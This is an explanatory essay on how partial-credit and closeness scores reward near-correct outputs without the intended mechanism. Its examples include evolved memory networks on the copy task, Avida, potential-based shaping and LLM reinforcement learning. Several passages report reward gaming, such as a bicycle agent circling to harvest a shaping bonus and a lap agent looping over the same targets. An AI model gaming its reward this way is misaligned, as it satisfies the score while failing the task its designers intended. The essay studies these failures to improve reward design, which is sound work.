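# How Partial-Credit Scores Reward Close Answers Without Rewarding the Intended Mechanism

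## A score that pays for close answers and not for using memory

In the training of artificial systems, partial credit is a score above the minimum for an output that is not fully correct. All-or-nothing credit, or binary reward, gives 1 for a fully correct output and 0 for anything else. Under binary reward, a learner that has never produced a right answer gets zero for every attempt, so the score doesn't distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones. The usual remedy is a closeness score, which rises as the output gets nearer to the target.

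Both schemes score outputs, but designers often also want the system to produce those outputs by a particular internal process, the intended mechanism. A closeness score can rise even when that process is absent. A small and unusually clear example is *HyperENTM*, in which Merrild, Rasmussen and Risi (2017), at the IT University of Copenhagen, evolved neural networks that were supposed to store information in an external memory and read it back. Their score fits on one line, and they themselves noted what it leaves out.

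### Evolutionary search and its score

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds from the better ones. *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of a robot that has to fetch a ball. The first generation makes random attempts. A fitness function scores each attempt by how close the robot got, and the high scorers become parents. Their offspring inherit the parents' parameters with small random changes (mutation), sometimes mixing those of two parents (recombination). The cycle repeats until a candidate scores well enough or time runs out.

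The algorithm uses only a candidate's score, not the reason it did well. This makes the method attractive when no one can write down how the parameters affect the error, but it also means the search can't distinguish between candidates that earn the same score in different ways. A robot that tracked the ball and slipped a metre short has the same fitness as one that happened to roll in the right direction and ended up equally close.

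Reward plays the corresponding role in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts by trial and error and a training method adjusts it towards actions that bring more reward. The two ideas are similar enough that researchers combine them. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, a later chapter of the same textbook, describes hybrid systems in which a network's fitness is the sum of the rewards it collects during a run.

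When the candidates are neural networks, the field is called neuroevolution. One of its standard methods is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with very simple networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Mutation then adds nodes and connections and changes the strengths of existing connections. *Continual and One-Shot Learning through Neural Networks with Dynamic External Memory* (Lüders, Schläger and colleagues, 2017) explains that new structure typically lowers fitness at first, so ordinary selection would remove it before it could become useful. NEAT therefore groups networks into species by genetic similarity and has them compete within their species, which gives new structure time to improve.

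### The copy task

The test that Merrild and his co-authors used is older than their network. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, devised it at Google DeepMind to find out whether a network could store a long run of arbitrary information and recall it. The network receives a sequence of random bit vectors (short rows of ones and zeros), one per time step, and must then recite the sequence in order. In the Copenhagen version a start signal opens the input phase and a switch signal ends it. After the switch the network receives no input from outside. With three vectors of three bits each, a run looks like this:

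| Time step | Input from outside | Output that earns a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start signal | none |
| 2 | 1 0 1 | none |
| 3 | 0 1 1 | none |
| 4 | 1 0 0 | none |
| 5 | switch signal | none |
| 6 | nothing | 1 0 1 |
| 7 | nothing | 0 1 1 |
| 8 | nothing | 1 0 0 |

Because the bits are random and the input is off during recital, the network can reproduce the whole sequence reliably only if it has stored it. If the bits followed a pattern, the network could work out later ones from earlier ones. If the input stayed on, the network could pass it straight through. Ten vectors of nine bits contain 90 random bits, which allow about 10^27 possible sequences, too many for guessing to be reliable.

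A network can store the sequence without an external memory. Graves and his co-authors also trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network whose internal state carries information from one step to the next, with no external store. It learned to copy sequences of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly, though it failed on sequences longer than those used in training. So a good score on the copy task is evidence that a network stored the sequence, but weaker evidence of where it did so.

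### The evolved Neural Turing Machine

A Neural Turing Machine has a neural network, called the controller, that can read from and write to a memory. In the original design, every read and write acted on all the memory locations at once, to varying degrees. This made the whole machine differentiable, so Graves and colleagues could train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

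Greve, Jacobsen and Risi (2016), in *Evolving Neural Turing Machines for Reward-based Learning*, replaced gradient descent with evolution. Evolution needs no derivatives, so their machine does not need the blurred reads and writes of the original Neural Turing Machine. It has a tape of memory cells and a single head, which writes and reads at one cell at a time. The tape begins with one cell and grows whenever the head moves past either end. One champion controller evolved for the copy task had a single hidden neuron, while the original machine had 100 hidden neurons and 17,162 parameters.

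At each time step, the controller receives the task inputs and what the head read at the end of the previous step. It outputs its answer to the task and instructions for the tape: a write vector w, a write gate i, a jump signal j and three shift signals (left, stay, right). The machine then performs four operations in a fixed order.

1. **Write.** The machine blends the write vector into the cell under the head, by the rule M(t) = M(t−1)·(1−i) + w·i, where M(t) is the content of that cell at time t. With i = 1 the new vector replaces the old content, with i = 0 the cell stays as it was, and with i = 0.5 the cell ends up halfway between the two.
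2. **Jump.** If j exceeds 0.5, the head moves to the cell whose content most resembles the write vector. The measure is the average absolute difference between the two vectors, number by number, so a smaller value means a closer match.
3. **Shift.** The head moves one cell to the left or right, or stays, according to which of the three shift signals is strongest.
4. **Read.** The content of the cell now under the head goes back to the controller as an input for the next time step.

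Merrild and colleagues kept this machine but changed the controller's genetic encoding. NEAT encodes each connection separately, which becomes laborious as the bit vectors get wider. They compared NEAT with HyperNEAT, which evolves a second, smaller network that computes the connection strengths from the positions of the nodes. Their HyperNEAT controllers connected inputs directly to outputs, with no hidden nodes. Such a controller keeps no information from one step to the next, so anything it needs to remember must be stored on the tape.

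Graves and his co-authors inspected their trained machine and found that it solved the task with a procedure a programmer might have written. It put each incoming vector in the current cell and advanced by one, returned to the start when the input ended, then read and advanced until the output was complete. The evolved machine can do the same. One successful network recorded by the Copenhagen group jumps exactly once per run, at the switch signal.

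That single jump takes more coordination than it seems to. The head finds its destination by content, so the beginning of the tape must hold something recognisable, such as a marker written at the start signal. At the switch signal, the controller must output a write vector that resembles the marker. But the machine writes before it jumps, so if the write gate is open at that moment, the machine copies the search pattern into the cell under the head, and that cell becomes as good a match as any on the tape. The gate must therefore be shut for the one step in which the jump signal fires. After the jump, the head must shift right from the marker to the first stored vector, just in time for the read. From then on, the head must move one cell per step, and the controller must pass what it reads to its outputs without garbling it.

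### What the fitness function measures

The score comes, on the authors' account, from the 2016 paper by Greve, Jacobsen and Risi. Write x for the network's output on one bit of the recital and x_t for the correct value, 0 or 1. The bit earns

f = 1 − |x − x_t| / 0.25

if the output is close enough to the target, and 0 otherwise. If the target is 1, an output of 0.95 earns 0.8 and an output of 0.9 earns 0.6. An output of 0.5 earns nothing, and neither does 0.1.

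The paper gives two cut-offs for how close an output must be to its target to earn credit: a distance of 0.25 in the text and 0.2 in the condition printed beside the formula. Credit falls smoothly to zero with the 0.25 cut-off, but with the 0.2 cut-off it drops abruptly to zero after reaching 0.2. An output of 0.78 for a target of 1 therefore earns 0.12 under the first cut-off and 0 under the second. The difference matters little here, because under either cut-off a bit earns credit only when the output is near its target, so moving an output from 0.3 to 0.7 when the target is 1 still earns no credit.

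A vector's score is the average of its bit scores, and a sequence's score is the average of its vector scores. Each candidate tries to reproduce 50 random sequences of 1 to 10 vectors, and its fitness is its average score, between 0 and 1. Bits in short sequences therefore count more. With nine-bit vectors, a bit is worth a ninth of the score of a one-vector sequence but only a ninetieth of the score of a ten-vector sequence.

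Merrild and his co-authors counted a network as a solution when its fitness reached 0.999. This strict threshold allows an average error of 0.00025 per bit, and one wrong bit in a single one-vector sequence of nine bits is enough to miss it. Each evolutionary run had a population of 500 and lasted up to 10,000 generations.

So a network needs nearly flawless recall to reach the top of the scale. The problem is with lower scores. Merrild and colleagues observe that their function rewards a network for gradually approaching the solution, but "does not actively reward the network for using the memory".

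A network still needs memory to reach 0.999 on the copy task, because the bits are random and the input is gone by the time the network has to reproduce them. Once the memory works, it also raises the score on every bit that a guess would have got wrong.

The formula for the score uses only the recited bits and the correct ones. It leaves out the content of the tape, the write gate, the jump and the position of the head. The network's output during the input phase, when all the storing has to happen, does not count toward the score either. Two networks that recite the same thing therefore get the same fitness, whatever they did with the tape.

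A network that writes every vector perfectly into its own cell, but has no connection from the memory input to the answer outputs, gives the same answers and gets the same fitness as it would with an empty tape. If the connection from tape to answer works but the write gate is stuck at zero, the network reads only an empty cell. A network that can both write and read but lacks the jump moves past the last stored vector into cells it has never written to, so what it stored doesn't improve its answers. A mutation that supplied only one of these parts would therefore give selection nothing to act on. A network can, however, earn points without storing anything, by guessing well.

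Evolution does not have to find all the parts at once, though. A network can copy any one-vector sequence without moving its head if it writes to a single cell, shuts the gate at the switch signal and reads the cell back. If the ten possible lengths are equally likely, about a tenth of the training sequences have only one vector, so the score rewards this network before it has the full procedure. Until a network combines writing, holding and reading, the score does not favour steps towards using memory.

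NEAT's species help a little here, since they give a network with unfinished structure some time before it has to beat the whole population. But members of a species compete on the same fitness, so the search still has no signal that the structure is worth finishing. The software that ran the NEAT experiments may even have worked against unfinished structure. Once networks grew past a set complexity, it switched to a simplification phase, in which nothing protects a connection that writes to the tape but does not raise fitness. The paper reports that this setting had a considerable effect on the results, but does not say that the loss of such connections was the cause.

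How much the gap matters also depends on the search method. Graves and his co-authors likewise scored their machine only on its outputs, using a standard error measure called cross-entropy, and it still learned to write and read. Its blurred memory may explain why. When every read draws a little on every cell, gradient descent can calculate how a small change in what the machine wrote ten steps ago would have altered the current error, and can adjust the writing accordingly. An evolutionary search has only one number per candidate and cannot make this calculation, so the same kind of score gives it less information about the memory.

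Evolution often succeeded with smaller vectors. In 20 runs at each vector size, plain NEAT found a solution in all 20 with one bit, 19 with three bits, 12 with five and none with nine. The score alone does not explain this decline, because wider vectors also require NEAT to discover more connections one by one. Still, the results show that a closeness score that is sufficient for a small version of a task can fail to guide the search to a solution on a larger one.

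Designers disagree about what to reward in such a case. Many still reward closeness, because a search needs some signal of improvement and a flawed signal may be better than none. Others reward only complete success. A more radical proposal is to select for new behaviour instead of progress towards the goal, on the view that the intermediate steps to a solution often do not look like the solution. Designers can also reward the mechanism itself, for example by giving credit for each vector that reaches the tape. Or they can leave the score alone and change the task until only the intended mechanism will work.

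## What a network can earn without remembering anything

The memoryless baseline is the best average score a system can get without storing anything about its inputs. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2015) used such a baseline to test how long trained networks could hold information. In its version of the copy task, a network received ten random symbols from a set of eight, followed by about T blanks. It had to output blanks until a signal arrived, and then the ten symbols in order. A network without memory does best by outputting blanks until the signal and then guessing the symbols.

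That strategy has an average cross-entropy error of 10·ln 8/(T + 20), which is 0.04 when T = 500. A network that guesses evenly among the task's ten symbols at every step has an error of ln 10, or about 2.3. Learning when to output blanks therefore removes 98% of the error, leaving only 2% for memory to remove.

Some networks never improve on the memoryless error. Arjovsky and his co-authors found that conventional recurrent networks ended up almost exactly there, except that the LSTM did better at the shortest delay, T = 100. *Learning to Adaptively Scale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an LSTM and the similar GRU stayed at the baseline throughout training with delays of 200 and 300. A new type of network that Arjovsky and his co-authors designed solved the task at every delay up to 500 under the same scoring method, so the score wasn't the only cause of these failures.

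### Four ways to score a guess

Merrild and colleagues did not report a memoryless baseline for their own copy task, but their scoring rule is enough to work it out. Suppose that each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Write x for the network's output and t for the target. Four possible rules are:

- **Linear closeness:** each bit earns 1 − |x − t|.
- **Squared closeness:** each bit earns 1 − (x − t)².
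- **Thresholded closeness:** as in the evolved Neural Turing Machine, each bit earns 1 − |x − t|/0.25 within 0.25 of the target, and 0 otherwise.
- **All-or-nothing credit per vector:** a vector earns 1 if every bit is within 0.25 of its target, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives the average score under each rule for four networks. Two don't use their memory, one reads it weakly, and one recalls everything.

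| Output during recital | Linear | Squared | Thresholded | All-or-nothing, 9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/512 |
| 0.6 for ones, 0.4 for zeros | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| perfect recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under linear closeness, every constant output scores 0.5 on average. An output of 0.3, for instance, scores 0.3 when the target is 1 and 0.7 when it is 0. Squared closeness favours hedging, because it penalises one large error more than two medium ones. An output of 0.5 is always off by 0.5 and loses only 0.25 each time, so the baseline rises to 0.75. Full recall then adds 0.25, half of what it adds under the linear rule.

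With the threshold, hedging by outputting 0.5 scores nothing, because 0.5 is too far from either target. But a network that always outputs 0 is exactly right on half the bits, so the baseline score is still 0.5. The weighting of short and long sequences doesn't change this baseline, because each bit scores 0.5 on average wherever it occurs.

Only all-or-nothing credit brings the baseline close to zero. With b bits per vector, any fixed guess is right on average once in 2^b vectors. For nine bits, that is 1 in 512, or about 0.002.

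### A faint memory can score worse than none

The third row of the table describes a network whose memory works but has too little influence on its answers. It stores every vector and reads each one back at the right moment, but outputs only 0.6 for a one and 0.4 for a zero. Rounding those outputs to the nearest bit would recover the whole sequence. Linear closeness gives this network 0.1 more than the baseline, and squared closeness 0.09 more. The thresholded rule gives it no credit, but gives 0.5 to a network that ignores its tape and always outputs 0.

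Stronger reading doesn't raise the thresholded score at first. If the network outputs 0.5 + d for ones and 0.5 − d for zeros, its score stays at 0 until d exceeds 0.25, and then equals 4d − 1. It matches the score of a constant output of 0 only at d = 0.375, when the network outputs 0.875 for ones and 0.125 for zeros. Under linear closeness the score would be 0.5 + d, so any increase in d would raise it.

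Biologists call such a stretch a fitness valley. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* describes the simplest case, in which two mutations are each harmful alone but harmless together. A population that starts with neither must pass through a less fit form to acquire both. Selection makes this less likely because carriers of the first mutation leave fewer descendants in which the second could occur.

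The alternative is to cross the valley in a single mutation, which can take a very long time. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (2019) discusses test problems with a built-in valley, where the search must change k particular bits out of n at once. At the usual mutation rate of 1/n per bit, the probability of doing so is below n^−k. With 100 bits and three required changes, that is less than one in a million per attempt. Higher mutation rates and recombination shorten the wait. These figures do not carry over directly to NEAT, which adjusts continuous connection strengths and protects weaker networks in their own species.

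A network can also avoid the faint reader's valley. Suppose it starts by always outputting 0, and its memory gradually raises the output only when the stored bit is a one. The zeros still earn full credit, and the ones earn nothing until their output passes 0.75, so the score stays at 0.5 and then climbs. Evolution can drift across this plateau by chance, though the steps along it don't improve the score. Whether the thresholded rule produces a valley or a plateau therefore depends on how the memory connection first affects the answers.

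A network that stores information without recalling it is also on a plateau, because writing to memory doesn't change the score if it never affects the answers. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* similarly distinguishes plateaus, where an intermediate mutation is neutral, from valleys, where it is harmful.

### What one remembered vector earns

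A memory can also be incomplete because it holds too little. For example, a network with a single tape cell might overwrite each vector with the next, so the cell holds only the last vector of the sequence when the switch signal arrives. If the network repeats this vector at every step of the recital, it gets the last step entirely right. At the other steps, the stored vector is unrelated to the target, so it matches about half the bits, as a guess would.

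For a sequence of L vectors, the thresholded score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5/L, which is 1 for one vector, 0.75 for two and 0.55 for ten. If all lengths from 1 to 10 are equally likely, the average is about 0.65, compared with 0.55 for ten-vector sequences alone. Including shorter sequences thus roughly triples the gain from remembering one vector, which makes it easier for the network to start learning to remember.

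A network that copies only one-vector sequences and guesses on the rest averages 0.55. Noise in the evaluation can hide a gain this small over pure guessing. Over 50 random sequences of nine-bit vectors, a pure guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 0.013. If 500 guessers were each tested on a different set of sequences, the luckiest would score about 0.54.

Under squared closeness, the one-vector network still earns 0.65, because its answers are all exact zeros and ones, but this is now worse than the 0.75 baseline for always outputting 0.5. To beat that baseline, the network would also have to detect when it was on the last vector and output 0.5 on the others. All-or-nothing credit per vector instead rewards remembering one vector, which raises the score from 0.002 to about 0.29 with nine bits.

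A score that rewards one kind of incomplete memory can penalise another. Squared closeness rewards a faint copy of the whole sequence and penalises an exact copy of one vector. The thresholded rule does the reverse, at least when the faint outputs fall on either side of 0.5. Of the four rules, only linear closeness puts both networks above the baseline.

Arjovsky and his co-authors trained a network that learned only part of its task. Their second test, the adding problem, presents a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, two of them marked, and asks for the sum of those two. Always answering 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.167. Remembering the first marked number and adding 0.5 for the second would halve that error, so the score rewards a partial memory. With sequences of 750 steps, the LSTM's answer had a correlation of 0.991 with the first marked number, and Arjovsky and his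 co-authors concluded that the network had simply found and stored that number.

### When a score favours the mechanism

As in these examples, a score favours the intended mechanism only where a partly built version of it scores higher than the best strategy available without the mechanism. If the partial version ties, chance determines whether it survives, and if it scores lower, selection removes it.

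A large reward for the finished mechanism does not meet this condition. Linear and thresholded closeness both have a baseline of 0.5 and give 1 for perfect recall, so a finished memory improves the score by the same amount under each. They differ in what they give the faint reader, which matters because an evolutionary search produces unfinished networks first. A low baseline isn't enough either, since all-or-nothing credit has a baseline near zero but gives the faint reader nothing.

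The condition applies again at every later stage, but the score to beat is higher. Once the one-vector network has spread, a new variant has to compete with 0.65 instead of 0.5. A mutation that makes the tape head advance at every step lowers the score to 0.5 if the network can't yet jump back to the start, so the order of the mutations matters. A jump at the switch signal is harmless while the tape has only one cell, since the head has nowhere else to go. If the jump comes first, a later mutation that moves the head can raise the score immediately, provided the search pattern matches the start of the tape.

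### When it helps to subtract the baseline

Even when a partial memory beats the baseline, its advantage depends on how the algorithm uses scores to choose parents. Under fitness-proportional selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the total fitness of the population. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, show that each type's share of the population is then multiplied by its fitness divided by the population average. Points that every candidate earns by guessing raise that average and reduce the partial memory's relative advantage.

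If one network scores 0.65 and another scores 0.55, the first leaves about 1.18 times as many offspring. Subtracting the baseline of 0.5 from both scores makes selection between the same two networks much stronger, because the scores become 0.15 and 0.05, a ratio of 3.

The same effect makes the faint reader spread more slowly under squared closeness than under linear closeness. It scores 0.6 to the best guesser's 0.5 under the linear rule, a ratio of 1.2, and 0.84 to 0.75 under the squared rule, a ratio of 1.12. By Goldberg and Deb's growth equation, which leaves out mutation and luck, a single faint reader among 499 such guessers would need about 34 generations to fill half the population under the linear rule and about 55 under the squared rule.

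Weak selection can stall a search even when there is no fitness valley to cross. In *Theoretical Analysis of Fitness-Proportional Selection*, Neumann, Oliveto and Witt (2009) studied OneMax, a problem in which a string's fitness is the number of ones it contains. Random strings already score about half the maximum, as guessers do on the copy task, so the best candidate is usually less than twice as likely to be selected as the worst. That preference is too weak to offset the damage mutation does to good strings. Neumann et al. proved that, for any population of polynomial size, their algorithm almost certainly needs a nearly exponential number of generations to produce a string with more than 99.7% ones.

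*Runtime Analysis of Fitness-Proportionate Selection on Linear Functions* (Dang, Eremeev and Lehre, 2019) extended the result to every function that adds up fixed weights for the bits, given a standard mutation rate and a sufficiently large population. It also proved that replacing the fitness with a suitable exponential of it makes the search efficient. The exponential also removes the effect of the baseline, because subtracting a constant from every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the algorithm compares candidates.

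Plain subtraction has a more limited effect. It helps most just above the baseline, where the first useful memories appear, but does little near the top, where scores of 0.95 and 0.90 have a ratio of 1.06 before subtraction and 1.13 after. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* describe a common variant called windowing, which instead subtracts the worst fitness in recent generations, so the zero point rises as the population improves.

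When selection depends only on rank, subtracting 0.5 from every score has no effect, because the algorithm assigns offspring by position and the order stays the same. Ranking also keeps selection pressure steady when scores are close together. But it can't help the faint reader under the thresholded rule, because a network with a score of 0 ranks last.

NEAT, which Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, combines the two methods. It gives each species offspring in proportion to the species' average fitness, and it removes the lowest scorers within each species before the rest reproduce. The baseline therefore affects how many offspring each species gets, but not which members NEAT removes.

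Their own test on XOR, a small logic problem with four cases, included a correction of this kind. They subtracted the total error from 4 and squared the result to give proportionally more fitness to networks closer to a solution. A network that always outputs 0.5 has a total error of 2, so squaring lowers its score from half the maximum to a quarter.

Subtracting the whole baseline would be risky in NEAT. A species that has learned to write to the tape but not yet to read from it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. If 0.5 were subtracted, it would get no offspring, and the search would lose the unfinished structure that speciation is meant to protect. Subtracting 0.4 would leave such a species some offspring and still raise the ratio between scores of 0.65 and 0.55 from 1.18 to 1.67.

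## The case for graded credit

Rescaling scores helps only if some candidates already score higher than others. Under all-or-nothing credit, they may all score zero. Suppose every sequence in the copy task had ten vectors of nine bits, and a network earned credit only for reproducing the whole sequence perfectly. An evolutionary run of the size that Merrild and colleagues used includes at most 250 million attempts, and random guessing succeeds about once in 10^27 attempts. Until a network that could remember whole sequences appeared by chance, every network would have the same fitness, and selection would pick parents at random.

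The main reason to give partial credit is the sparse-reward problem, where a search gets no guidance because the score never varies. A graded score can provide some guidance, though it may also mislead the search or leave it stalled on partly correct outputs.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning face the same problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which every step of a generated answer earns 0 except the last, which earns a reward for the whole answer. The training method is usually a policy gradient, which makes a model's outputs more likely in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the average. GRPO, a common version, uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem. If all the answers fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.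 With groups of 16 and a success rate of 1%, all the answers fail 85% of the time.

### Paying for components

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested whether a search needs intermediate rewards. It used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could only reproduce. Its descendants could gain extra processing time by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings.

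The most valuable function was EQU ("equals"), which outputs 1 wherever two input strings agree and 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's processing speed by 32. Eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16, depending on how many nand operations they needed.

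The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tried out about 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with every reward, because their genomes stayed smaller and they reproduced faster. But they had no selection to preserve the simpler functions.

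The middle row covers every way of leaving one or two simpler functions unrewarded, with ten populations per scheme. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 schemes, so no single function or pair of functions was indispensable. A designer can therefore give graded credit without knowing the exact route to the goal, as long as enough of the possible intermediate steps earn credit.

The simpler functions helped because EQU reused their parts. In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions. The last mutation changed only one instruction because nearly everything else was already in place.

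Avida rewarded an organism for a function only if all 32 bits were correct, so the grading came from having nine functions to reward, not from closeness to the right output. A closeness score could have ranked the organisms very differently. XOR, for example, outputs 1 wherever the two inputs differ, which makes it the exact opposite of EQU. If programs were scored by how many bits matched EQU, XOR would get none right, while a program that always outputs 0 would get about half. But XOR takes four nand operations, and a fifth that inverts its output turns it into EQU. Avida multiplied an organism's speed by 16 for performing XOR.

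Even with these rewards, some mutations on the way to EQU lowered fitness. In the population the researchers studied closely, the mutation just before EQU appeared disabled NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When they reversed that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it lost the ability. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Component rewards can bring a population to a fitness valley, but it may still need luck to cross it.

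Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that useful simpler ones could lead to. They answered that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a fair answer for biology, but an engineer still has to find such simpler functions. Each simpler function in Avida also produced its own output that the software could check. In the copy task, writing a vector to the tape produces no such output.

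### When a progress bonus makes circling profitable

Avida rewarded each function only once in an organism's life, however often the organism performed it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, designers often give extra reward for intermediate progress at every step to speed up learning. This practice, called reward shaping, can give an agent a reason to make the same progress over and over.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and losing none on the rest. *Misalignment from Treating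 Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent meant to complete a lap went round in circles hitting the same targets.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. To help the agent find the goal, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right between positions. A step back then gives −1 and the step forward again gives 2, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth.

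The remedy is to charge for lost progress at the same rate. Give the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, give the goal 9 as well, and add to each move the change in value it brings about. A move to the right still earns a bonus of 3, but a move to the left now loses 3. The total rewards for an agent that starts at the left-hand end are:

| Route to the goal | No bonus | Bonus for moving right | Bonus equal to the change in value |
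|---|---|---|---|
| straight there | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| with one step back and forward again | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| with ten such detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, every detour adds 1 to the total, so the agent does best by never arriving. In the last column, every total is 9 higher than without a bonus, and each detour still lowers the total by 2.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this repair works in general. Let Φ(s), the potential, be any number the designer assigns to each state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

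F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. The example above had no discounting, so γ was 1 and F was the change in potential.

Over a run of T steps, from a starting state s_0 to a final state s_T, the extra rewards add up to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The sum telescopes. The potential of each state along the way enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign and the same discount, when it leaves, so the two cancel. Of what remains, Φ(s_0) depends only on where the run began, which the agent didn't choose. The other term fades to nothing in an endless run with γ below 1. If runs do end, the designer can remove the term by giving every final state a potential of 0. (In Klassen's example a value of 9 did no harm, because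 the goal was the only final state and there was no discounting.)

The extra reward therefore shifts the total by the same amount whatever the agent does. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each state. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen points out that the expected total of any policy shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s). A nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal.

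### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem does not cover how fast an agent will find an optimal policy. It holds for any potential, including one that increases as the agent moves away from the goal and so encourages it at first to go the wrong way. The most helpful potential is the total reward an optimal agent could still expect from each state. With that potential, the agent can find the best move by looking one step ahead, but a designer who knew those totals would already have solved the task.

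In practice, designers use estimates. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent had to cross a grid in which each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gave the approximate number of moves still needed, and the potential was the negative of that number. Such estimates are harder to make for a walking robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most reports of faster learning with potentials come from grid worlds and other low-dimensional systems, and that most successes in robotics used simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

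*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes one such bonus. An agent had to come within 100 metres of a destination. It received early rewards from 200 metres away, and these rose in proportion to its progress until they equalled the full reward at 100 metres. To prevent circling, the researchers gave the early rewards only once per location, and only while the agent was getting closer. They acknowledged that the agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer path.

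Telescoping also makes potentials useless to a search that uses only total rewards. If a network's fitness is the undiscounted sum of its rewards over a run, and all runs start in the same state and end at a potential of 0, then potentials shift every network's fitness by the same constant. The extra rewards can help a method that learns from individual steps, but they don't change the differences in fitness that evolution selects on. If the designer doesn't set the final potential to 0, each network gets extra fitness according to how near the goal it finished. This is a closeness score again, and the theorem no longer applies.

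The definition of the state sets a further limit. Bicycle potentials depend on where the bicycle is, and a potential for the copy task could likewise depend on the signals and vectors the network has received. But the input arrives on the same schedule whether or not the network stores it, so such a potential gives the same reward for storing a vector as for ignoring it.

If the state includes the tape, the potential can be the number of input vectors the tape holds. The network then gains a point when it stores a vector and loses a point when it overwrites one, even before it has learned to read. The theorem still applies, because the trainer treats the tape as part of the situation in which the network acts. Yang and colleagues define a language model's state as the prompt plus all the text the model has generated so far. That state already includes any intermediate results the model writes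 down, so a designer can reward them.

### Progressive point matching

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for giving partial credit for long chains of reasoning. A language model breaks a reference solution to each training problem into reasoning points, which are intermediate results that later steps can build on. A typical example is a lemma. Two different proofs of a lemma reach the same point, because the rest of the argument can use the lemma regardless of how it was proved.

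The state of an attempt is the set of points it has reached. If the reference solution has n points, the last of them the final answer, then φ(s) is the number of those points in state s. A segment of the attempt earns the increase in φ that it brings about:

r̂ = φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t).

An established result stays established, so φ never falls and the model earns nothing for deriving the same lemma twice. But a simple count of the points reached can still score a failed attempt above a successful one. Suppose a reference solution has ten points. One attempt reaches nine of them and then fails, while another takes a shorter route that passes through only three of them and ends at the right answer. The count gives the failed attempt 9 and the successful one 4.

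To prevent this, Fu and colleagues arrange the points in a graph of prerequisites. A point counts as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, even if the attempt skipped the point itself. Since every point is directly or indirectly a prerequisite of the final answer, a correct answer earns credit for all n points. The shorter route in the example now earns 10.

With this rule, the progress reward has the same optimal policies as all-or-nothing reward for the final answer, provided that some policy can reach the answer with certainty. An attempt starts with φ = 0, so its rewards telescope to φ(s_T), the count at the end. That count is at most n, and it equals n only if the attempt has reached the answer. A policy's expected total is therefore n exactly when it reaches the answer with probability 1, which is also when its expected all-or-nothing reward is at its maximum.

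The proviso matters because the two rewards can otherwise favour different policies. Suppose a problem has ten points and only two policies are available. One gets the answer half the time and otherwise reaches no points, averaging 5. The other always reaches nine points but never the answer, averaging 9. The progress reward favours the second policy even though it never solves the problem, while all-or-nothing reward favours the first.

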